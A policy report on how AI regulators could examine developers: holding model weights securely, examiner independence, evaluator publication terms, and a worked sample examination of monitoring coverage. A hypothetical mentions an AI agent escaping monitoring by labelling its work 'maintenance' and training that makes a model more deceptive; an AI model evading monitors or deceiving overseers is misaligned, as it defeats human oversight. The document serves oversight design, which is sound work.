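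Mistral reports that three weeks of additional reinforcement learning raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line tasks, from 28 to 41 percent. The model also used 30 percent fewer output tokens on that test. Its refusal rate for malicious cyber requests rose from 95 to 97 percent, and customers could no longer turn its reasoning off completely. These are the company's own figures, but a developer has little reason to exaggerate how quickly an agency's copy becomes outdated. An agency that copied the preview on 6 October and relied on it in November would have underestimated the model's Terminal-Bench score by almost a third.

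The agency's copy would also keep the old filters and standing instructions after the developer had changed them in the product.

To keep up, the agency has to check, install and compare every new version. If five developers each update their main model every three weeks, and each update takes one engineer two days, the work takes about 170 working days a year, which is most of a full-time job, not counting any testing. Two days may well be too low an estimate for an unfamiliar model that needs 16 chips.

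The agency doesn't need every version, though. It could require developers to deposit a hash whenever they change the model. It could also send the same few hundred prompts to each public product every week and request a new copy only when the answers change. Old copies are still useful, because if a customer complains in March about something a model did in October, the agency should test the October version.

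### What agencies have taken before

Drug regulators offer the best precedent for moving data. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States sends the FDA the results for each patient in its trials, in standard electronic formats, and the FDA's statisticians rerun the analysis. The data could still be false at the source, which is one reason the FDA also conducts inspections.

The trial of the painkiller Celebrex shows how having the full data can help a regulator. In 2000 a medical journal published six months of results, in which patients on Celebrex had fewer ulcers and ulcer complications than patients on older painkillers. The trial lasted longer than that, and the FDA had all the data. Its reviewers concluded that the full results didn't show an advantage for Celebrex in serious ulcer complications, the outcome the trial was meant to measure.

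Having the data doesn't settle every dispute, but it can let both sides work from the same records. In 2010 an FDA reviewer, Thomas Marciniak, examined individual patient records from a trial of the diabetes drug Avandia and found serious heart problems missing from the company's count. Researchers at Duke University later reassessed the trial, and in 2013 their findings largely matched the trial's original results.

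Trial data suits this arrangement better than a model does. The results don't change after the trial ends, an ordinary computer can analyze them, and the FDA spent years getting companies to use common formats. No common format exists for a package of weights, serving code and filters.

Financial firms resisted a much milder demand for source code. In 2015 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, proposed that automated traders keep their source code in a repository and show it to the CFTC or the Justice Department on request, without a subpoena. Firms objected that the code was their most valuable secret, and one commissioner, Christopher Giancarlo, doubted that the agency could keep it safe. In 2016 the CFTC offered to require a vote of its commissioners before each request, but it abandoned the plan in 2020. An AI agency that asks for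 weights can expect the same objections, and they would be more justified because weights are much more valuable to a foreign government than a trading program is.

Governments already test AI models in classified settings, but they may not have copies of the models. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that CAISI, the American testing center, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow testing in classified environments. CAISI had already run more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and developers had supplied versions with reduced safeguards. The article doesn't report whether any developer handed over weights. The agreements aren't evidence that one did, because a government can test a model in a classified environment that the developer or a cloud company operates.

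In January 2025 OpenAI, a closed developer, announced that it would install the weights of one of its reasoning models on Venado, a government supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for scientists to use in research. A developer may be much less willing to give the same weights to an agency that could fine it.

In September 2025, US Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would create a testing program at the Department of Energy and require developers of the largest models to provide whatever the program needs on request, which may include source code, training data and weights. A developer that deployed a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The department runs laboratories that guard nuclear secrets, so it has more experience protecting sensitive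 information than most agencies that might regulate AI.

### Three agencies that lost control of data

Regulators have a poor record of protecting what companies give them. In April 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US bank regulator, told Congress that intruders had read its executives' and staff's emails. The emails included highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition that the OCC used in its examinations. Bloomberg reported that the intruders had access to about 100 accounts and 150,000 emails, starting in mid-2023.

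JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon responded to the breach by sharing less information electronically with the OCC, according to Bloomberg. The breach therefore damaged supervision as well as privacy. An AI agency would have the same problem if developers had a good reason to stop sending it files.

The European Medicines Agency disclosed a cyberattack in December 2020, while it was reviewing the first COVID-19 vaccines. Intruders accessed documents about the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, and Moderna said the intruders had also seen some of its documents. Stolen material appeared online in January 2021, and the agency found that someone had altered some of the correspondence in ways that could undermine trust in vaccines. Pfizer and BioNTech said that nobody had broken into their own systems. They continued with the review, as they had little choice when they needed the agency's approval.

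In January 2024, intruders reached an online system that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) used for its chemical security program. The system held companies' site security plans, assessments of their weak points and personal details of people they had submitted for vetting. The data was encrypted, and CISA found no evidence that the intruders had taken any of it. CISA still wanted those people warned, but it had no contact details for them, so it asked the companies to do it. Congress had let the program's legal authority expire six months earlier, so CISA was holding sensitive files for a program it could no longer enforce. An AI agency should set a date for destroying each copy of the weights or data it receives, and keep to that date regardless of what happens to its legal authority.

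The intruders used email accounts and systems that the agencies had connected to the internet. An agency could avoid most of these attacks by keeping weights on isolated machines, but its examiners would still email one another about a model's weaknesses, and a working method for getting past a model's safeguards can fit in one message. The agency should therefore protect its findings almost as carefully as the weights, and leave documents in the developer's data room when it only needs to read them.

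### Leaks from developers

Developers have had breaches too. In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work, but didn't reach the systems that held the models. The New York Times revealed the breach more than a year later. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, with copying hundreds of confidential files about its AI chips and data centers to a personal account.

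Nobody is known to have taken the weights of a closed model in either case. Two known leaks of weights began with copies that developers had given to outsiders. In 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody posted the weights on a public forum. In January 2024 a compressed copy of a Mistral model appeared online. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an employee of an early customer had leaked it.

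These leaks suggest that extra copies add risk, but they don't show that an agency would be less secure than a developer. Meta and Mistral had shared the files fairly freely, with none of the protections a regulator would use. Developers also have no reason to publicize thefts they can keep quiet, and the public record is too thin to estimate how often weights are stolen from either developers or agencies.

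### Five levels of security

In its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, proposed five security levels for weights. Each level should probably stop an attacker of a certain strength.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
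| 3 | A criminal group or an insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | A routine operation by a leading intelligence service | 100 people, one year, $10 million |
| 5 | A top-priority operation by the most capable services | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

RAND judged that nobody could yet reach the fifth level and that developers would need government help to do so. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have since published a first draft of its requirements, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They belong to a nonprofit task force that wants developers to be able to reach the level by 2028 or 2029. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed.

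The draft would put the most important models on a network with no outside connection. Inside that network, anyone who runs, trains or studies a model would have to work in a "weight enclave", a more isolated set of guarded machines within a single building. Equipment at the boundary would physically limit how fast data could leave. Larger transfers would have to go on encrypted drives, so a courier would have to carry the weights of Mistral Large 4, which would otherwise take 14 minutes to transfer.

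Two of the draft's rules would cause trouble for examiners. The enclave would run only software that had been tested and digitally signed, so an examiner who changed her analysis program during a test would have to wait for approval of the new version. At an agency's own site, agency staff could sign the program, which would keep the developer out of the decision. The draft also calls for staff to screen incoming data for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. Examiners routinely use such prompts, so the agency would need an exception for them.

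Agencies can't buy this level of protection today. Thiergart and colleagues say that commercial AI chips lack some of the features they want, and doubt that private companies can vet staff thoroughly enough without government involvement. A national security agency already has cleared staff and guarded buildings, so its copy might be safer than the developer's.

Even a well-protected copy gives thieves another target. If they have a 2 percent chance each year of stealing a model from the developer and an independent 3 percent chance of stealing it from the agency, their chance of getting it from at least one is 1 − 0.98 × 0.97, or about 5 percent. These percentages are invented, but a second copy can only raise the total risk as long as the original stays where it is. RAND therefore advised developers to keep all copies on a small number of closely monitored systems.

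If an agency held models from several developers, a thief who broke in could steal all of them. The agency would therefore attract stronger attackers than any single developer does, and it would need security strong enough to protect the most valuable model it held.

Outsiders can also compromise a model without taking it. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven kinds of risk from outside evaluation, including accidental exposure, stolen login details and access that lasts longer than the work. Google supported the project, which does not cover government regulators. But a regulator's employee can lose a password as easily as a private evaluator's employee can, and the paper's recommendation to put time limits on access applies equally well to both.

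### A sealed copy

An agency could get much of the benefit of custody without keeping a model running. It would store the encrypted package on offline drives in a vault and open it only for a specific reason, such as a serious incident or a dispute over an earlier test. Drives cost far less than 16 specialized chips, and the agency could rent a server for the few weeks it needed one.

If the developer holds the decryption key, the agency needs the developer's permission again to open the file. If the agency holds it, a single dishonest employee with access to the vault could open the file. A standard cryptographic method splits the key into three parts, any two of which can rebuild it. The agency, the developer and a court-appointed officer could each hold one part. The developer then couldn't block a test that the officer had approved, and neither the agency nor the developer could open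 the file alone.

The agency should run the model once before it seals the package, because an untested encrypted file may be incomplete. It should also keep the exact versions of the software the model needs and a list of chips that can run it. After a serious incident, the law could require the developer to seal a copy of every model involved within a day or two, before anyone deletes or retrains the original.

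## Keeping examiners independent

An agency that can open a sealed copy of a model no longer needs the developer's permission to test it, but its examiners may still be reluctant to report what they find. In the extreme case, which economists call regulatory capture, a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Even without bribery, an examiner who has lunch with a developer's engineers every day may come to share their view of which risks are realistic. She may depend on them to explain the data and on the company's computers to search it. She may hope for a job at the company that pays several times her government salary. If the company can send her away, she also has a reason to phrase her findings gently.

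METR has disclosed several of these pressures. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, METR acknowledged that access to unreleased models and free computing gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies. It also shares a research center with some of their staff, and people on the project had close personal relationships with company employees. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but it uses free tokens from developers for research, engineering, and evaluations.

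### Resident examiners at banks

In 2009 William Dudley, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why the bank's supervisors had missed so much before the 2008 crisis. The roughly two dozen people Beim's team interviewed described colleagues who deferred to the banks they oversaw and feared contradicting their own superiors. One employee said he had seen regulatory capture set in within three weeks of starting work. Supervisors also spent so long seeking agreement among themselves that they weakened their findings. Beim recommended hiring people who would speak up.

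The best-known test of that advice was the case of Carmen Segarra, a lawyer who joined the New York Fed in late 2011. She worked in its team at Goldman Sachs and secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings before the New York Fed dismissed her in May 2012. ProPublica and the radio program This American Life published excerpts in 2014. In one, Fed staff discussed a meeting about a deal that a senior colleague had called legal but shady. One team member suggested telling Goldman that the team's questions weren't a criticism, so that the bank would keep disclosing such deals.

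Segarra had also concluded that Goldman lacked an adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and said her superiors had pressed her to change that finding. The New York Fed denied dismissing her over the finding, and a court threw out her lawsuit on legal grounds. Segarra chose what to record and journalists chose what to broadcast, so the excerpts can't establish how often examiners held back, but they do show that examiners with legal powers can worry about losing a firm's cooperation.

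In 2014, a year after an international panel reviewed its supervision, the OCC, which supervises national banks, announced a formal program for rotating large-bank examiners and committed to reconsidering where resident teams should work. In 2017 it published a review of its work at Wells Fargo, where employees had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. Its examiners had known of about 700 whistleblower complaints in early 2010, but the OCC found no record that they had investigated. The examiners may have been too close to the bank or too busy, but in either case having them there full-time didn't ensure that anyone followed up.

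### Evidence against simple capture

Radhakrishnan Gopalan, Ankit Kalda and Asaf Manela found in *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* (2021) that after the OCC closed some of its field offices, the banks those offices had supervised paid out more cash, borrowed more relative to their capital and ran a higher risk of failure than similar banks. If closeness had made supervisors lenient, these banks should have become safer. The examiners had lived near the banks but hadn't worked inside them, so the study supports the value of local knowledge but doesn't settle whether examiners should work inside the bank.

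Hopes of a job in banking don't clearly make examiners lenient either. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Sumit Agarwal and colleagues compared federal and state supervisors who took turns examining the same banks. Federal supervisors were almost twice as likely to lower a bank's rating, but the researchers found no sign that job prospects explained the states' leniency. In the same year, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi found that more regulators left for private jobs when enforcement was intense. Banks may value people who understand strict rules, so being strict could improve an examiner's job prospects.

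However, Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann reported in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. A patent examiner makes many separate decisions about individual firms, often with little review, while a bank rating usually passes through several people. Examining an AI developer could resemble either job, depending on whether anyone checks the examiner's conclusions.

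### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepts the risk of familiarity and tries to limit it. It normally stations at least two resident inspectors at each operating nuclear plant. They work there every day and live nearby, but NRC policy has long limited them to seven years at a site. They may not own shares in the companies that run the plants. Managers from the regional office visit to check that the inspectors are still objective, and specialists from outside carry out many of the technical inspections.

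These rules didn't prevent the NRC's best-known failure of on-site inspection. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a large cavity in the reactor's steel lid. The leak had gone on for years with NRC inspectors at the plant. GAO concluded that the NRC had incomplete information and had assumed the plant was well run. A new inspector might have questioned that assumption sooner, but the NRC has never tested whether seven years is a better limit than three or ten.

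### Seven safeguards

**Public funding.** An agency that pays its own examiners can keep them working after an unwelcome finding. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) argues for independent institutes with stable funding and their own computers, and notes that nearly 80 percent of the world's AI computing power is privately owned. The money could come from a compulsory fee on all developers, as long as none of them can withhold its share. Public pay isn't enough by itself. The New York Fed's examiners worried about offending Goldman even though Goldman wasn't paying them.

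**Assignment by the agency.** The strongest evidence for having the agency assign examiners comes from an experiment with 473 factories in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For about half of the factories, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely than those in the usual system to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The changes were made together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed.

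An AI agency could copy most of that package, but it couldn't draw evaluators at random from a long list. NPR reports an estimate that only a few dozen organisations worldwide do this work. The agency could at least choose from a list of qualified teams and let the developer object only to a specific conflict or security risk.

**Rotation.** The link between returning inspectors and medical-device recalls supports rotating examiners, and so does the New York Fed's experience. But a team loses knowledge when examiners leave. In 1983 the agency that supervised savings banks moved a regional office from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of its supervisory staff left. John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche found that savings banks in that region then took more risks and failed more often. An AI agency could rotate examiners every two or three years, one at a time, so that someone on the team always knows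 the developer's systems.

**A second reviewer off site** should grade some of the evidence without seeing the on-site examiner's grades. Suppose the two read the same 100 alerts about a developer's AI agents and disagree about 14, and the on-site examiner gave the milder grade in 12. If neither tended to be milder, a split that uneven would happen just over 1 percent of the time. The agency should then look for a reason, which may be that the on-site examiner knows something the reviewer doesn't. The arrangement fails if a team leader can quietly overrule both, so each should be able to put a dissent on file. The NRC has a formal procedure for this.

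**Cooling-off periods.** Under federal law, a senior examiner who oversaw a bank for at least two months in her last year of service can't work for that bank for a year after leaving. If a ban covers only the bank, the bank can still get a former examiner's help through its advisers. Rohit Bansal left the New York Fed in 2014 and joined Goldman, which advised a bank he had supervised. New York's financial regulator found that Goldman let him work on that bank's business despite his restriction, and that he obtained confidential Fed documents from a former colleague. Goldman paid $50 million to settle. An AI agency's ban should therefore cover the developer's advisers and major investors as well as the developer.

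A ban should also apply to people coming from a developer, who may still own its shares. Apollo Research bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. But longer bans shrink an already small pool of candidates. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have had some contact with the companies.

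Bank supervisors keep their ratings secret but can still order a bank to change. Outside evaluators cannot order a developer to change, so they need the right to publish their findings, which is their main way to put pressure on it. A regulator needs this right less urgently, but without it nobody outside can tell whether the regulator has ignored a serious finding.

**The agency should record every refused request**, including its date, the reply, the reason given and the conclusion that the missing evidence could have changed. No study has measured how well such records work, but they take little effort to keep and let readers judge how much to trust a clean result. SecureBio, for example, disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days to evaluate Astra before release, but it received four. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, states in its disclosure standard, AEF-1,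 that an evaluation often needs at least 20.

A transfer of the model to the agency removes the need for only some of these safeguards.

| Safeguard | Does the agency still need it once it holds the model? |
|---|---|
| Public funding | Yes, and more of it, because the agency has to pay for chips and engineers |
| Assignment by the agency | Mostly not, if its own staff run the tests |
| Rotation | Less, though a specialist can grow attached to one company from a distance |
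| Second reviewer | Yes, but the work is easier because the reviewer can repeat tests on the same file |
| Cooling-off periods | Yes, because an examiner may want a job at a company she has never visited |
| Right to publish | Yes, because the transfer agreement may restrict what the agency can reveal |
| Record of refused requests | Not for tests on that copy, but still for logs, interviews and newer models |

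The agency would also still depend on the developer for engineering help and for the next version. Hatheway similarly argues that CAISI, the American testing center, can't easily be a demanding examiner wherever the tests take place, because it works through voluntary agreements and describes itself as the industry's main point of contact in government.

### Three sets of principles

On 18 September 2026, more than 100 researchers and leaders of evaluation groups signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Its five conditions cover independence, a range of evaluators and viewpoints, transparency, protection from retaliation, and access. Four days later, OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessments. The table compares them with Apollo's proposals for embedded evaluations and its general rules on conflicts and publication.

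| Subject | AI Evaluator Forum | OpenAI | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to examine | Models, serious incidents, and the company's training, deployment and safeguards | Safety cases and safeguards, among four areas | The developer's own safety claims |
| Access | Equal to that of senior employees who do comparable work, except for customers' and other third parties' data | Company and assessor agree on it before testing | Close to that of employees where the work needs it |
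| Conflicts of interest | No ownership by the developer, no other significant business with it, and no payment that depends on findings | Assessors disclose conflicts | Staff with a financial interest stay out of the evaluation |
| Publication | Evaluators have full editorial control, with limited and temporary redactions | Assessors control their findings; the company gets time to fix problems and may request redactions | Apollo refuses work that would misrepresent its results, and limits who sees sensitive information |

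OpenAI and Apollo both start from the developer's claims. Constantin explains that OpenAI defines a safety claim as a specific assertion that can be tested with evidence, and a safety case as a structured argument built from such claims. OpenAI also wants assessors to ask the demanding question of whether its training rewards deception. But the Forum's list would let evaluators investigate an incident even if no safety case mentioned the risk.

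The larger difference is in how assessors get access. If they have to agree on it with the company first, the company can refuse, and their only option is to decline the work. The Forum wants evaluators to have the same access as a senior employee by default, with exceptions allowed for third parties' data. It also wants them to be able to speak privately with staff and take concerns directly to the company's board.

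The Forum's protections against retaliation include continued funding after an unflattering report and limits on lawsuits. Many of the letter's signatories run or work for organisations that would benefit from its terms, so a regulator has a reason to set the terms itself. However, the conditions on ownership and payment would restrict the evaluators too.

Anthropic likewise says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. But its joint business group with Accenture seems not to meet the Forum's first condition. Goodfire is a less obvious case. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion before making it an assessor, and that Goodfire declined. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but readers of Goodfire's findings should know about the offer.

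### The dispute over publication

In September, Anthropic's chief executive said outside evaluators should publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI endorsed editorial independence a few days later. In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited two unnamed people familiar with the talks, who said both companies had been asking for strict control over publications as recently as the 5th. They said the companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to rivals. The companies had discussed having employees watch the evaluators work, and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once.

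Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports, and said it redacted confidential information and let evaluators disclose major redactions. Reuters had also seen a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent, but didn't name the company. Such a clause can work as a veto if the developer decides what is confidential.

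The talks with Anthropic had progressed by 8 October, and a week later the company announced terms for METR. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly dispute without revealing the hidden text.

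Those terms don't apply to every evaluator. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier.
- Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge.
- The third adds employee-like access, and METR was the only member in October.

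A new evaluator has to earn the company's permission to publish its findings about that company, which gives it a reason to make its first report agreeable. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares METR's role to that of resident bank examiners. The comparison fits the desks and computers, but a bank can't choose its examiners or end their access.

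Under its agreements in November, OpenAI can't demand redactions from Apollo simply because a finding is unfavorable, and Apollo may explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This keeps office rumors out of what Apollo publishes, but it also lets OpenAI hold back a true account that Apollo can't establish independently. Apollo can still tell readers that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

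Transluce will publish which of its requests for access OpenAI approved or declined. It can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive its unredacted findings. But Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A similar clause would have kept the public from seeing the most important findings about the attack on Hugging Face, because an internal model was behind most of it.

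### Telling secrets from unwelcome findings

Developers have good reasons for some redactions. Anthropic says some safety information could help malicious actors, and details of computing and training are commercially sensitive. A report may also describe an unfixed security flaw or quote a customer's private conversation. The AI Evaluator Forum accepts redactions for security, public safety, privacy, customers' information and intellectual property, as long as the process has a time limit.

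Intellectual property causes the most trouble, because the same fact can interest a competitor and matter for safety. An agency could handle a disputed passage by asking the developer four questions:

1. Who could use this passage to cause harm, and how?
2. Would the developer ask for the same cut if the result were favorable?
3. Can the examiner remove the harmful detail and keep the finding?
4. When will the reason for secrecy end?

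Suppose an examiner reports that an AI agent escaped monitoring in 31 of 40 attempts by labelling its work "maintenance". An attacker could use the label, so the developer has good reason to hide it until engineers fix the flaw. The success rate would help an attacker much less, and the developer would probably be happy to publish it if the attack had failed all 40 times. The public version should therefore disclose that a labelling flaw let the agent escape monitoring in 31 of 40 attempts, and the label can be published later, on an agreed date.

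The second question requires guessing what the developer would have done, so the agency should also compare the request with favorable passages the developer has already published. If the developer has published a monitor's success rate, it can't reasonably call the failure rate a trade secret.

Sometimes an examiner can't report a finding without revealing a trade secret. For example, an examiner might conclude that a new training method makes a model more deceptive, but naming the method could help competitors. The public report could then state that training increased deception and by how much, and mark where text is missing. The regulator should get the full version, and an officer independent of both sides should decide any dispute, as with results that leave a secure data room.

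Readers also need to know when a conclusion rests on evidence they can't see. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR tried to mark each place where non-public evidence had influenced its conclusions. That evidence included five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version of its risk report and answers to more than two dozen questions.

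## One examination planned from start to finish

Rules on sampling, access and redactions work best if an agency sets them before it needs them. The example below combines them in one plan. The agency, developer and events are invented, and the staff days, prices and results are assumptions. Only the facts credited to a named source are real.

The agency has powers like those of the European Commission. The developer has released a model with 700 billion weights and makes three claims:

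- The released model is the one that passed its safety tests.
- Monitoring covers 99 percent of the actions of the developer's internal AI agents.
- The developer removed from the training data every document with a workable method for making any of 12 listed nerve agents.

The lead examiner first gets the developer to agree in writing to three definitions. An action is one command from an agent. Monitoring covers an action if the monitoring software analyses it within an hour. Internal agents include those running in practice environments.

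### Where to check each claim

For the released model, the agency chooses a sealed test on a rented machine in a neutral data center and also queries the model through ordinary customer accounts. The file in the developer's test records, the file on the test machine and the model that answers customers must match. Examiners can check the two files against each other with a deposited hash, but they can check the customer model only by comparing its answers with those from the test machine.

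A test on the developer's own machines would be quicker to arrange. But the examiners couldn't prove which model had produced the responses, and the developer could read the prompts the examiners planned to send through customer accounts. A custody transfer would give equally good evidence about the file, but the agency would have to guard the weights and would learn no more about what customers get.

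The agency chooses to examine the monitoring claim on site because examiners have to ask engineers why an action has no monitoring record and watch how staff handle alerts. Examiners with a read-only account could draw the same sample remotely, so the agency sends only two people and the others work from their own office. It decides against copying the logs into a data room because examiners would see only what somebody had exported.

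The agency chooses to have the training data, 40 terabytes of text, copied to a secure data room at a university computing center. Searching on the developer's machines would avoid the copying, but the examiners could lose their work, as the newspapers suing OpenAI did. If the agency took the whole dataset into custody, it would have to guard billions of documents that have nothing to do with nerve agents.

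### The calendar

A staff day is eight hours, and the agency pays $5 an hour for each AI chip it rents.

| Week | Step | What happens | Staff days | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before week 1 | Deposit of hashes | On release day the developer deposits hashes of the weights, filters and standing instructions, then a hash of its logs every day | 1 | – |
| 1 | Document request | The agency asks for test records, filtering code, a list of training datasets and a description of the monitoring, all due in 15 days | 3 | – |
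| 3–4 | Remote review | Four examiners read the documents and interview staff by video for five days | 20 | $1,000 |
| 5 | Unannounced visit | Two examiners spend three days on site and one day travelling | 8 | – |
| 5–6 | Sampling from an independent index | The team checks 3,000 agent actions | 12 | Under $100 |
| 6–8 | Data-room search | Software narrows ten billion documents to 1,000, and two chemists read them | 25 | $6,000 |
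| 9 | Sealed test | The model answers 500 of the developer's safety prompts and 1,000 everyday ones on eight chips | 10 | $4,000 |
| 10–11 | Findings | The team drafts its report and a second reviewer checks the evidence | 20 | – |
| 12–14 | Reply | The developer has 21 days to respond | 5 | – |

The plan takes 104 staff days and about $11,000 in computing over 14 weeks. Computing costs little because most of the work is matching records and running short tests. The agency would need a far bigger budget if the examination turned into an incident investigation like METR's at OpenAI, which used about $400,000 in credits.

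The 25 days for the data room include five in reserve, in case the examiners have to repeat a search.

The developer deposits its first hashes before it knows what the agency will examine. It then learns from the document request that an examination has begun, so only the date of the visit is a surprise. The developer would have about a month to rewrite its logs, but the new versions wouldn't match the daily hashes. During the remote review, the examiners find out which systems record what agents do, so the two who travel know what to ask for. Both sides also approve the code for the sealed test in those weeks, because leaving the approval until later could delay the work in week 9.

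Every request needs a deadline. Under the European Commission's July rules, a provider that wants more time must ask before the deadline and give reasons, and the Commission considers whether the delay would harm its investigation. The Commission can also set a minimum speed for the access it requests, since a provider could otherwise use a slow connection to stretch a week of testing into a month.

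### What 45 missed actions show

The examiners follow the steps in the OCC's *Sampling Methodologies*, a handbook for American bank examiners. They define the population, choose a tolerance rate (the highest error rate they will accept) and a confidence level, calculate the sample size, and draw the items at random.

The population is the 40 million actions that agents took in the four weeks before the visit. The tolerance rate is 1 percent, because the developer claims 99 percent coverage, and the confidence level is 95 percent. The examiners choose a sample of 3,000 actions. With a sample of 300, four or five misses would give a range of about 0.1 to 2.9 percent, which is too wide to show whether the true rate is above or below 1 percent.

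An action that the monitoring software missed won't be in the monitoring log, so the examiners draw the sample from the log of a server that approves each agent's commands and is run by a different team. PCAOB's *AS 1105*, a standard for auditors of American listed companies, requires auditors to test whether information from the company is accurate and complete, or to test the controls meant to keep it so. The examiners therefore pick 300 changes that agents made to the developer's code and look for each one in the server's log. They find all 300, so the log is probably missing no more than about 1 percent of such changes.

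Before drawing the sample, they write down how they will interpret it. With 20 misses or fewer, the whole 95 percent interval is below 1 percent, which supports the claim. With 43 or more, the whole interval is above 1 percent, which refutes it. Any number in between is inconclusive.

Software finds a monitoring record for 2,840 of the 3,000 actions. Two examiners read 300 of these matches to make sure they are real, then spend about 40 hours with engineers tracing the other 160 actions. For 115 of those, a record turns up under a different identifier. The remaining 45 have none, so the miss rate is 1.5 percent, with an approximate 95 percent interval of

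0.015 ± 1.96 × √(0.015 × 0.985 / 3,000) = 0.015 ± 0.0044

or 1.1 to 1.9 percent. If the developer really missed only 1 percent, a sample this large would include 45 or more misses about 0.6 percent of the time. The examiners may conclude that monitoring covered less than 99 percent of the logged actions in those four weeks. Their best estimate is 98.5 percent, which means that the software missed about 600,000 of the 40 million actions, or somewhere between 430,000 and 770,000.

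The examiners can't conclude that the missed actions were harmful or that the developer lied. The developer was close to its target. With a true miss rate of 1.5 percent, a sample of 3,000 would contain at least 43 misses only about two times in three. The formula assumes that the examiners drew actions one by one. If they had picked 30 agents and checked 100 actions from each, most of the misses might have come from two or three agents, and the real uncertainty would be greater.

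The result also doesn't cover actions missing from the server's log. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI says its monitoring misses less than 0.1 percent of the traffic from its internal coding agents, mainly in custom or local setups. An agent on an engineer's own machine might also bypass the approval server, so the examiners ask each team about such setups separately.

### A refused dataset

In week 6, the data room receives 63 of the 64 datasets on the developer's list. The missing one contains three million journal articles that the developer licensed from a scientific publisher. The developer explains that its contract forbids putting the articles on another organisation's computers, and offers to search them itself and send the results.

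The agency first asks for the reasons in writing within five working days, including the exact contract clause and who would suffer harm. It also rejects the developer's offer to run the search itself, because the examiners couldn't tell whether the developer had used the right search terms or searched every article.

OpenAI made a similar offer in the newspapers' lawsuit. National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) recounts that the newspapers and other plaintiffs wanted 120 million of the tens of billions of ChatGPT conversations OpenAI keeps. They accepted OpenAI's proposal of a 20 million conversation sample with identifying details removed. In October 2025 OpenAI offered instead to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. A magistrate judge ordered it to produce all 20 million, partly because unrelated conversations could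 still bear on OpenAI's defense. A district judge upheld the order in January 2026 and found that no authority required the court to choose the least burdensome method. The ruling applies to American lawsuits and wouldn't bind a regulator, but the agency can use the same reasoning.

Goyal and colleagues suggest that a company could offer more queries or computing power in place of deeper access, but neither would settle a question about training data.

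The agency then sends the dispute to a neutral reviewer, who has ten working days to decide it. She is a retired judge and works with a technical adviser. Under the agency's rules, trade secrecy can change how the examiners get the data but not whether they get it. The reviewer finds that the contract does forbid storing the articles at a university but allows the developer to disclose them to public authorities. She therefore rules out the data room and orders the developer to give the agency a limited copy.

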